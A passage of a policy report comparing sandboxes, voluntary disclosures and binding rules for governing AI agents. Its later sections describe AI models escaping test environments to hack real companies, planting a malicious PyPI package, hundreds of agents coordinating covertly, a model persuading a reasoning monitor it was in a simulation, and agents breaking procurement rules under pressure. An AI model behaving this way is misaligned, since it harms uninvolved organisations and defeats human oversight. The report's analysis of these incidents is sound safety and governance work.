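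One Norwegian report concerns NAV, the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict who would still be on sick leave some weeks later so that its staff could avoid unnecessary meetings. The report concluded that NAV could use such a model to support staff decisions, but that its legal right to train the model on past cases was much less certain. Another public body could use this finding to spot the same obstacle in its own project before spending money on it.

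Another covers NTNU, a Norwegian university that was considering Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot can search anything its user has permission to open, so it can reveal confidential files that the university had failed to restrict. Any organisation that connects an agent to its files has the same problem, and can start by correcting its access permissions.

Anyone can read the reports, but there is little public evidence on who does or whether organisations outside the sandbox have changed anything as a result. The most promising British case is Jisc, which provides digital services to universities and colleges. It used the ICO's sandbox to develop a code of practice for analysing students' data to support their wellbeing. Because universities already use Jisc's services, the code has a better chance of reaching them than a report on a regulator's website.

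### Sandboxes for AI

The FCA now runs two schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and artificial data for early experiments. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms in its first round, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to launch a system and want to test it on real customers.

Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA's scheme tests the whole system a firm plans to use, including its controls and human oversight, because the risks depend on how the firm uses the model. The firm first discusses its system and the main risks with the FCA and Advai, a specialist AI testing company. They then examine whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the market, and all three evaluate the results. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised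 Terms of Reference* say that the FCA may consider guidance or waivers, but the scheme does not cover auditing or technical certification.

The first group, which joined in October 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS. Its projects include agentic payments, checks for money laundering and support for investment decisions. The FCA (2026) expects this group to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

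The evaluation could include the error rates that most of Singapore's case studies lack. But the FCA will seek approval before it publishes confidential information, and firms may not want to disclose how often their agents fail. Brown and Piroska's third objection also applies, because the FCA and Advai will be evaluating tests they helped design.

Fifteen places across two groups cannot directly improve the weakest firms, especially when large banks hold several and Scottish Widows is in both groups. Any wider effect will depend on what the FCA publishes, including the good-practice material that already draws on its AI Lab.

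Singapore has focused on testing. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to develop AI testing tools, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The organisations had to decide which failures mattered in their own setting, and often had to create test data because nothing suitable existed. Testers sometimes had to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and when they used one AI model to grade another, people had to check the grades. These lessons apply to the invoice agent, which might pay the right amount after opening a file it should not have.

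In July 2025, IMDA followed the pilot with a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents and risks such as data leaks and hidden malicious instructions. The sandbox helps firms find testers and gives them technical advice, but it does not relax their legal duties. As with City Developments, the outside testers make a published case more credible but also share the credit for it.

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The July amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Small firms get priority and generally take part free of charge, so weaker firms that apply have a better chance than under the FCA's scheme.

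Under the Act, a provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, although it remains liable for any harm to others. At the end of the sandbox it receives an exit report, which authorities and assessment bodies must take into account favourably when they check whether the system complies.

Other firms may never see the exit report, because publication requires the agreement of both the provider and the authority. A provider whose agent performed badly can refuse, so the published reports are likely to favour successful tests. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons as well as good practice. These may be more useful to weak firms, if the authorities include enough detail.

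The new timetable leaves little time for learning before the rules apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, providers will have four months to use it before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. A typical test in the FCA's sandbox takes six months.

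## What have voluntary AI commitments and disclosures shown so far?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Some also publish reports on how they manage risk, including the risks of agents. Researchers who compared some of these promises with what the companies disclose found the largest gaps in security and safety testing.

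### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then built a framework for organisations to report voluntarily how they apply the code, and published 25 reports in 2025. A simpler version with direct questions about agents opened in May 2026, and 31 organisations reported between June and September (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*).

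Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Russo and Choi (2026) report in *Governing agentic AI* that 20 of the 26 (77%) describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how their lifecycle risk management covers agents. Only eight (31%) assess the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory, connections to other systems and place in the firm's work.

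This difference matters to the wholesaler because the same model could run an agent that only reads the ledger and one that can instruct the bank, and assessing only the model would give both the same result. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise that asks which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action". The wholesaler could answer those questions about its invoice agent on one page.

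All these figures are self-reported. The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them, and it warns that its recognition of participants neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the code. The most informative figure may therefore be the number of organisations that build or deploy agents but describe no specific practice for identifying the risks, which is six. They volunteered to report, the form asked about this, and they knew their answers would be public, so an organisation with such a practice would probably have mentioned it.

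The 31 participants range from OpenAI and Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school, and at least 15 of them had also reported in 2025. They are a tiny share of the organisations that use agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents, more than 1,200, said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

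Some firms also see a commercial benefit in reporting. Salesforce, which reported in both years, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that transparency is an advantage over competitors.

Brookings, an American think tank, assessed the first round of reports, found uncertainty about whom they were for, and called for stronger verification. The new version combines tick-box and written answers, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice. This does not make the answers more reliable, and ticking a box is easier for a firm than describing a control in detail.

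### What practitioners told the OECD

For *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), the OECD also interviewed people at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies that deploy agents and public bodies. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) write in *Putting agentic AI systems to work* that none reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks whose results they could check and whose mistakes were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, where a person had to review or approve the next step.

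Park's (2026) Korean summary of the paper, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황*, adds that organisations commonly required approval before irreversible actions such as payments and deleting data. In customer support, for example, an agent would search internal documents and draft a reply, which an employee would correct and send.

IMDA recommends much the same controls, so careful organisations in several countries seem to agree on the basics. But a ban on "unrestricted" autonomy is easy to comply with, because a firm that blocks a single tool has restricted its agent.

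The sample probably also favours careful organisations, since taking part was voluntary. According to Park, the OECD contacted 74 organisations and 25 agreed to take part, nine of them Japanese. All 25 already worked on agents or used them. The paper describes its findings as illustrative and as the organisations' own views, not measured effects.

The interviewees did discuss unsolved problems, including a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and disputes over which organisation is responsible when several are involved. A small firm could learn more from these answers than from the statement that nobody allows unrestricted autonomy.

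### What developers disclose about their agents

Buyers often lack public information about the safety of AI agents. Staufer and colleagues tried to record 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Eight of the facts concerned safety, such as protections against harmful actions, test results and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

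| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser or device | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

An invoice agent would probably belong in the first row, although the Index leaves out specialised products.

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The project's website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

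In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead researcher Leon Staufer attributes part of the gap to the many developers who document the safety of the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the agent they built on it. The Hiroshima reports have the same weakness, since only eight of 26 organisations assess the whole system.

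The Breeze agents from HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer management software, are an example of what a buyer might see. They have security and privacy certifications, and an outside firm has tried to break into them. Staufer and colleagues found no account of how the firm ran the test or what it learned. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

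The interviews and the Index may both be accurate, because the OECD heard how careful organisations set up their agents, while the Index also covers what the products let careless customers do. On six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then completes its task without human involvement.

A developer whose entry lacks test information may have run the tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four offered substantive comments. Other developers may have ignored an academic survey. Still, the buyer of an undocumented agent cannot tell whether its developer tested it.

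The Index also cannot show how the weakest suppliers behave. It included only agents with a large public following, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined certain industry bodies or safety commitments. A small company selling invoice agents to wholesalers would probably not appear.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers gave ample information about what agents could do but little about safety. The second edition used different criteria to choose agents, so comparing the two cannot show whether disclosure improved.

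Researchers could use a third edition to test the effect of a binding rule. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. The EU's transparency duty took effect the following August. Examining the same agents again could show how many developers had changed this default, and whether developers had also disclosed more about safety testing, which the duty does not cover. Yearly counts of device makers' disclosure policies allowed a similar comparison for Britain's law.

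### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' original wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. The researchers turned this commitment into three questions about cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access.

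Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

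Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Half of them received full marks by default because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators.) A company might have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34%, because a reward can only attract people who know about it.

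The scores measure how much evidence companies published, not whether signing changed their conduct. The study did not compare companies before and after they signed, or compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. Its automated search also covered evidence from the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done months before signing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The association publishes guidance on safety frameworks, which may have helped. But its members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety documents, so much of the gap could be a selection effect. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that followed two months later, at 69% compared with 45%.

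Vague promises were hard to score. Companies had promised to protect children, for instance, without specifying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They recommend more precise commitments suited to each company's role, and propose that companies report after six months on what they did. Such reports would be most useful if they separated new measures from existing ones.

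### Has anyone followed Singapore's framework?

It is also unclear whether Singapore's framework for agents, published by IMDA, has changed anything. More than 60 companies gave feedback on it, but the framework gives no figure for how many firms follow it or have changed their practices because of it.

A survey could supply that figure. IMDA would need a random sample of Singapore's businesses, since its own contacts are more likely to know the framework. Interviewers would first ask whether the firm uses agents, then which controls it has and when it introduced them. They would mention the framework only at the end, so that firms did not credit it out of politeness, and would ask some firms to show the settings on screen.

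IMDA could test whether its examples cause any change by sending its next case studies to a random half of the firms and comparing the two halves a year later. Suppose half of all firms already require approval for an agent's payments, and the case studies raise this to 60% among firms that receive them. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 390 firms with payment agents in each half. If only one firm in five reads the case studies, the difference shrinks to two percentage points, and each half would need nearly 10,000 such firms.

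IMDA might struggle to find that many firms with payment agents. It could instead phone a smaller group to explain the examples, but the trial would then measure the effect of personal advice as well as publication.

### The value of a public record

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can accept these weaknesses and still argue that it creates a record others can check. The White House study is good evidence for this. Wang and colleagues could score the companies because the companies had published documents, and they released every score with its justification. They also cite research on an older ranking of technology companies. That research drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the ranking gave campaigners useful information.

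In the United States, the FTC can act against a firm that breaks a published promise, as it did with TRUSTe. But as with early privacy policies, this gives careless firms a reason to make no promises.

Outsiders can check only some claims, such as whether a developer rewards people for reporting flaws or whether its agent identifies itself to websites. One of the most important claims in the Hiroshima reports is that a firm's risk assessment considered everything its agent could reach. Only a regulator, an auditor or a customer with a contractual right to look inside the firm could check that.

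Disclosure may also help governments write later rules. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, though they still had no monitoring mechanism. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the Hiroshima reports and the EU's instruments as complementary.

The eight organisations that assess whole systems are some evidence that firms can do it, and the micro-enterprise among them suggests that the work need not be expensive. But lawmakers also need to know why other firms don't do it, and whether any tried and gave up. The Hiroshima reports don't cover firms that never took part, so officials would have to ask those firms directly before deciding what a rule should require.

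## Which features of AI agents make governing by example harder?

A published example is most useful when another firm can copy the control and expect a similar result. With AI agents it often can't, because the result depends on the model, the tools and the people around the agent, all of which change quickly. Most of these difficulties affect binding rules too. Rules have a clearer advantage where harm falls on outsiders, who have no say over the firm's controls, and where a firm could otherwise choose not to disclose its failures.

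### When models under test entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that year in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

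In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

An outside AI security firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises, and other developers used it too. Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular for a similar break-in. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems during one of Irregular's tests in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other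 two. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the company was real.

If a regulator had published a case study of one of these developers at the start of the year, it would have described a specialist outside tester and an isolated environment with no internet access. Everyone involved would have believed the description, and a smaller developer could have copied the setup, hired the same tester and had the same accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A case study of that layer would not have shown that the others were missing.

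Publishing a failure did more good. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Anthropic announced its first three incidents days after OpenAI's disclosure. This is good evidence that one firm's account of a failure can change what another firm does, although Anthropic had the staff and stored records to act on it, whereas a wholesaler might not have kept its agent's logs.

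A law requiring isolated testing would probably have failed, as the case study would, because the firms thought they were complying. A duty to check the isolation before every test would have been more likely to work. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make this check, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access.

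Any firm could copy that last piece of advice in a few minutes. But Anthropic requires partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the practices on its list, which gives them a stronger reason to comply than example alone.

### A copied control may not transfer

The wholesaler's approval step guards against wrong payments, but it would not stop an agent that only reads files from revealing one to the wrong person. Even when two firms' agents do the same job, a control that works with one model can fail with another.

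In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to choose one of five toner cartridge suppliers. Three had no environmental certificate, charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The assistant also received a note from the legal department about a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The researchers varied the wording of the note, the fine and the pressure from managers and colleagues, and ran each combination 25 times.

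When the note plainly required certified suppliers and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. In another version, which added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time. The cheapest certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so an assistant that treated the unlikely fine as a price would break the rule.

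The researchers also tried instructing the assistant to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asks, a control that would be easy to copy from a case study. The last column shows how much the instruction raised compliance on average when a colleague pressed the assistant to choose a cheaper supplier.

| Model | Complied with a clear rule, no fine mentioned | Complied with a clear rule and a small, unlikely fine | Gain from the added instruction under pressure |
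|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 76 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 54 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 24 points |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 9 points |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 7 points |

A firm using Grok could truthfully report that one sentence had greatly improved its agent, while a firm that copied the sentence into an agent built on GLM would gain almost nothing. The second firm would have to run its own test to find this out, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

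The study's most dramatic figures need careful interpretation. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but this includes tests in which the assistant was told the regulation was not mandatory, so choosing a cheap supplier broke no rule. Urgent deadlines cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, but that test used a neutral note, which mentioned a regulation without plainly ordering the assistant to use certified suppliers. The assistants only recommended a supplier, and the twelve models did not include the strongest now available. The differences between models are more reliable, because every model faced the same conditions.

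A detailed legal rule would have much the same problem. If a law required firms to add the sentence, a firm using GLM would comply and still have a badly behaved agent. Laws that regulate results avoid this. For example, a bank that must refund unauthorised payments has to do so whichever model started them.

Soft law poses an extra difficulty if firms paste it into their agents' instructions. Compliance by Grok and DeepSeek collapsed when the researchers changed "expects" to "recommends". An agent given IMDA's phrase "should consider" might reasonably treat the advice as optional, as the regulator intended.

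### Case studies go out of date

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check screens the agent's actions. A small firm that had copied a case study from that spring and relied on the default approvals would have lost that control when the default changed.

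An agent's underlying model can change just as quickly. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. But newer models are not always better. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on Anthropic's tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, so a firm that tested its controls with a better-behaved model and then switched to Mythos 5 could have made its agent more dangerous.

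A firm's account of an incident can also become outdated as the firm learns more. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong. Its fuller analysis found that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A regulator that published the July account in August would have taught other firms that fixing the test environment was enough.

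Legislation also goes out of date, and it takes longer to update than examples do, as the AI Act's treatment of accuracy suggests. IMDA revised its whole framework within four months of launching it. But being quick to update only helps if someone reviews the old cases, and a small firm may find an old one through a search engine years later. Regulators could at least print the model's version and a review date on each case.

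### Attackers adapt

An AI agent that processes invoices reads documents written by strangers, who can put instructions in them. The language model receives its owner's instructions and an attacker's text as a single stream of words, so it sometimes follows the attacker's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes three weaknesses that the security firm Tenable found in Google's Gemini assistant. One let an attacker plant instructions in logs, the automatic records of events on a computer system, that were read by an assistant that helps customers manage Google's cloud services. The attacks could succeed with little or no deception of the user, so training staff to spot suspicious messages would have been a weak defence. Google has fixed all three weaknesses, but fixing known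 attacks does not prevent new ones.

A good record is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Suppose a firm truthfully reports that its filter blocks 99% of malicious messages. If an attacker sends 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. An attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later messages more likely to work.

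Tests can easily miss rare accidents, even when nobody is attacking the agent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a firm that ran 500 tests would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one incident, and it would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance.

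Publishing a control in detail also helps criminals. If fraudsters read that a company checks every payment above £5,000, they can send an invoice for £4,900. Leaving the figure out of a case study protects the company but makes the example less useful to firms trying to copy it. A threshold written into law is just as public and applies to every firm at once.

### Other people bear much of the harm

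An agent's mistakes can hurt people outside the firm, such as suppliers whose bank details it reveals. Responsible Care's record suggests that firms are slower to adopt safeguards that protect outsiders than safeguards that protect themselves.

The 2026 incidents harmed organisations uninvolved in the tests. Two of the first three that Anthropic disclosed had not noticed the intrusion, according to Chan. Irregular emphasised in its own account that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems or a leak of a customer's data, but its customers are the AI developers. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said this statement was probably true as intended but could mislead readers because of where it appeared.

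Binding rules work better here because they can give victims a claim and make firms consider losses they would not otherwise pay for. But a company cannot sue over a break-in it never notices, so a liability rule needs a duty to tell the victims. Anthropic and Google say they made sure the affected organisations were notified. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

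The victims' own security also matters. Irregular reports that the website several models attacked lacked common precautions, so most leading models could easily exploit it. The weakest firm in that case may not have used an AI agent, in which case it had no reason to read a case study about controlling one. It would have gained more from the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials.

### Some users have no compliance staff

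Someone who runs a business alone can install OpenClaw, the open-source assistant in Singapore's collection, and connect it to their email in an evening. They may not know that IMDA exists, whereas large companies employ people to read regulators' publications.

Rules are also hard to apply to the same people. The AI Act does not treat someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes as a deployer, and a regulator is unlikely to inspect a one-person business even where the law applies. A fine large enough to deter a bank would be out of proportion for a hobbyist.

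Default settings can reach both groups. According to the developer blog Hyrax, the August change to Claude Code left auto mode optional for enterprise customers and those who use Claude through cloud services. The customers least likely to have a security team got the new check automatically, while larger ones could choose whether to use it.

This works best when one company controls the product. An open-source project can also ship safer defaults, but users can stay on the old version or edit the code. Safeguards also depend on the model. Anthropic runs automatic checks for prohibited hacking on its generally available models, and these should cover someone who connects a home-made agent to one of them. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has to supply any such checks themselves.

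### People stop checking what they approve

In most of the detailed case studies, a person approves the agent's riskier actions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this control. People who have to approve many harmless requests also stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is how often people stop a dangerous command. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands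 (89%), and its rate did not fall during the session.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers interrupt it less. It says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The figures also concern technical commands, which can be hard to read, and a clerk who knows the wholesaler's suppliers might do better with invoices. But the decline within a session is worrying for anyone who approves payments in large batches, because a fraudster may be able to exploit the clerk's reduced attention to the last of a hundred invoices.

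People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of its individual requests. A firm might therefore get more careful review from one approval of a whole payment run than from a hundred separate approvals. But a plan cannot show what the agent will do if it later reads a malicious invoice.

Users also trust agents more as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users automatically approve everything the agent does in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more freedom. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that this change may come partly from users setting up the product the way they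 like it. Either way, a case study written in the first month of a rollout probably describes closer supervision than the agent will get later.

The agent itself can pressure the approver. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent in one of its tests had created fake online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the test is poor evidence about ordinary products, but it shows that an approval step can fail even when the approver is paying attention.

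Specialists make similar mistakes. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training exercises, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. Automated checks can also fail. The check in auto mode would have stopped two of Anthropic's three main incidents. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued persuasively that it was in a simulation.

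Binding rules have the same weakness if they only require a person to approve what an agent does. The AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of fatigue does not reduce it. A law that required a person to approve every command would have mandated the control that caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

### Several companies share one control

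A case study usually has one author, but an agent's safety can depend on several companies, from the model's developer to the deployer. Each company can describe its own part accurately without anyone checking how the parts fit together.

The testing incidents followed this pattern. The AI developers had switched off or reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Irregular had built the environment and given its fictional company a name that belonged to a real website. Each step made some sense by itself. Internet access can be useful in such a test, as Irregular argues, because real attackers have it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for AI testing.

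Copying can make such problems larger. Hiring an outside specialist is good advice, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents linked to the same specialist. If a regulator showcases a firm's controls and its supplier, many readers may hire that supplier and be affected by its mistakes.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks whether the model's provider or the deployer should make the final decision on what an agent does. Wang compares frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that most put more responsibility on the organisation using the AI, though the EU leans more towards the provider. Wang would let the provider decide whether a powerful model is safe to release, but give the deployer the final decision on each important action. The provider does not know the deployer's contracts, customers or approval chain,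 and does not bear the consequences of a bad payment.

This division makes sense for the invoice agent, though Wang uses it to support a system of action records that he developed. Its weakness is that a deployer, such as a wholesaler, could have final authority over an agent it has no practical way to judge. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their models did not predict which ones would follow a rule.

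Divided responsibility is a problem for law too, especially when a deployer changes an agent's purpose. But a law can at least specify who must pay or answer questions, whereas a case study has no effect on the companies it leaves out.

### Agents can fail together

Testing each agent alone may miss problems that arise when agents exchange information. One agent can pass a mistake to another, which treats it as a fact. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Stability Solutions, the blockchain company in Singapore's collection, runs 26 agents, which form 325 possible pairs, before counting larger groups.

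METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the company's Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Testing one agent in isolation could not have shown what hundreds would do once they could communicate.

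These were test agents with a hacking task, and anything so dramatic is unlikely in an office. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent, with no attempt at coordination. Still, agents do respond to news about each other. In the purchasing study, when researchers told some assistants that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% in one condition. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 points for Grok and 41 for NVIDIA's Nemotron. The researchers wrote these messages themselves, so the result shows only how agents react to such news.

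IMDA advises firms to consider the risks of several agents working together, but a case study can describe only the combination that one firm ran. A rule that assesses one system at a time also misses the risks that arise from combinations. Limits at the point of harm are more robust. If the bank refuses to send more than £20,000 a day from the wholesaler's account, that limit applies whether one agent or twenty agreed to the payment.

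### Outsiders cannot see whether a control is running

Nobody outside the wholesaler can see whether its approval step was switched on last Tuesday.

Even the company may not know about every incident in its own tests. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A case study published that spring saying that no test had gone wrong would have been false, even though Anthropic would have believed it.

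Outsiders have to rely on what the firm releases. Irregular's account used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total, and Woodward told The Record that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The AI Security Institute's report on its own incidents was much better because it named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review.

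An outside reviewer does not solve the problem unless it can see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even readers who trust that statement cannot tell whether Anthropic's report left anything out. METR's investigation of the four hacking incidents has broader terms, including access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

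Access to records may not be enough either. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed, so an auditor would also need evidence from outside the agent, such as the bank's own list of payments.

A firm's records are more promising for detecting ordinary rule-breaking. In the purchasing study, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 cases where they chose an uncertified supplier, so a supervisor who read their explanations could have found most of these cases. In the rest, the models did not mention the regulation. Two of the most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5, had the highest rates of omission, so the breaches of a model that breaks few rules may still be hard to find.

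A regulator with inspection powers can demand these records, which gives binding rules an advantage over case studies if the regulator uses those powers.

### The argument for examples

Defenders of governing by example can use much of this evidence. If controls work differently with each model and products change every few months, a detailed law is likely to require the wrong thing. The approval figures are their best support, because Anthropic replaced manual approval, a weak control, with one that caught more than six times as many dangerous commands in its test. A law requiring manual approval would have made that change illegal. ypyl's *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises the company's earlier study as recommending that policymakers make it possible for people to intervene, instead of imposing rigid controls.

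The variety between models also supports the use of showcased examples. Okamoto and colleagues recommend that firms rewrite legal requirements as commands for models that are sensitive to wording, and leave out the amount of a fine for models that weigh it against the savings. A regulator could put such advice in a regularly updated collection, but it would be absurd in a statute. Anthropic also published its advice to testers a month after its first disclosure, far faster than a legislature could have acted.

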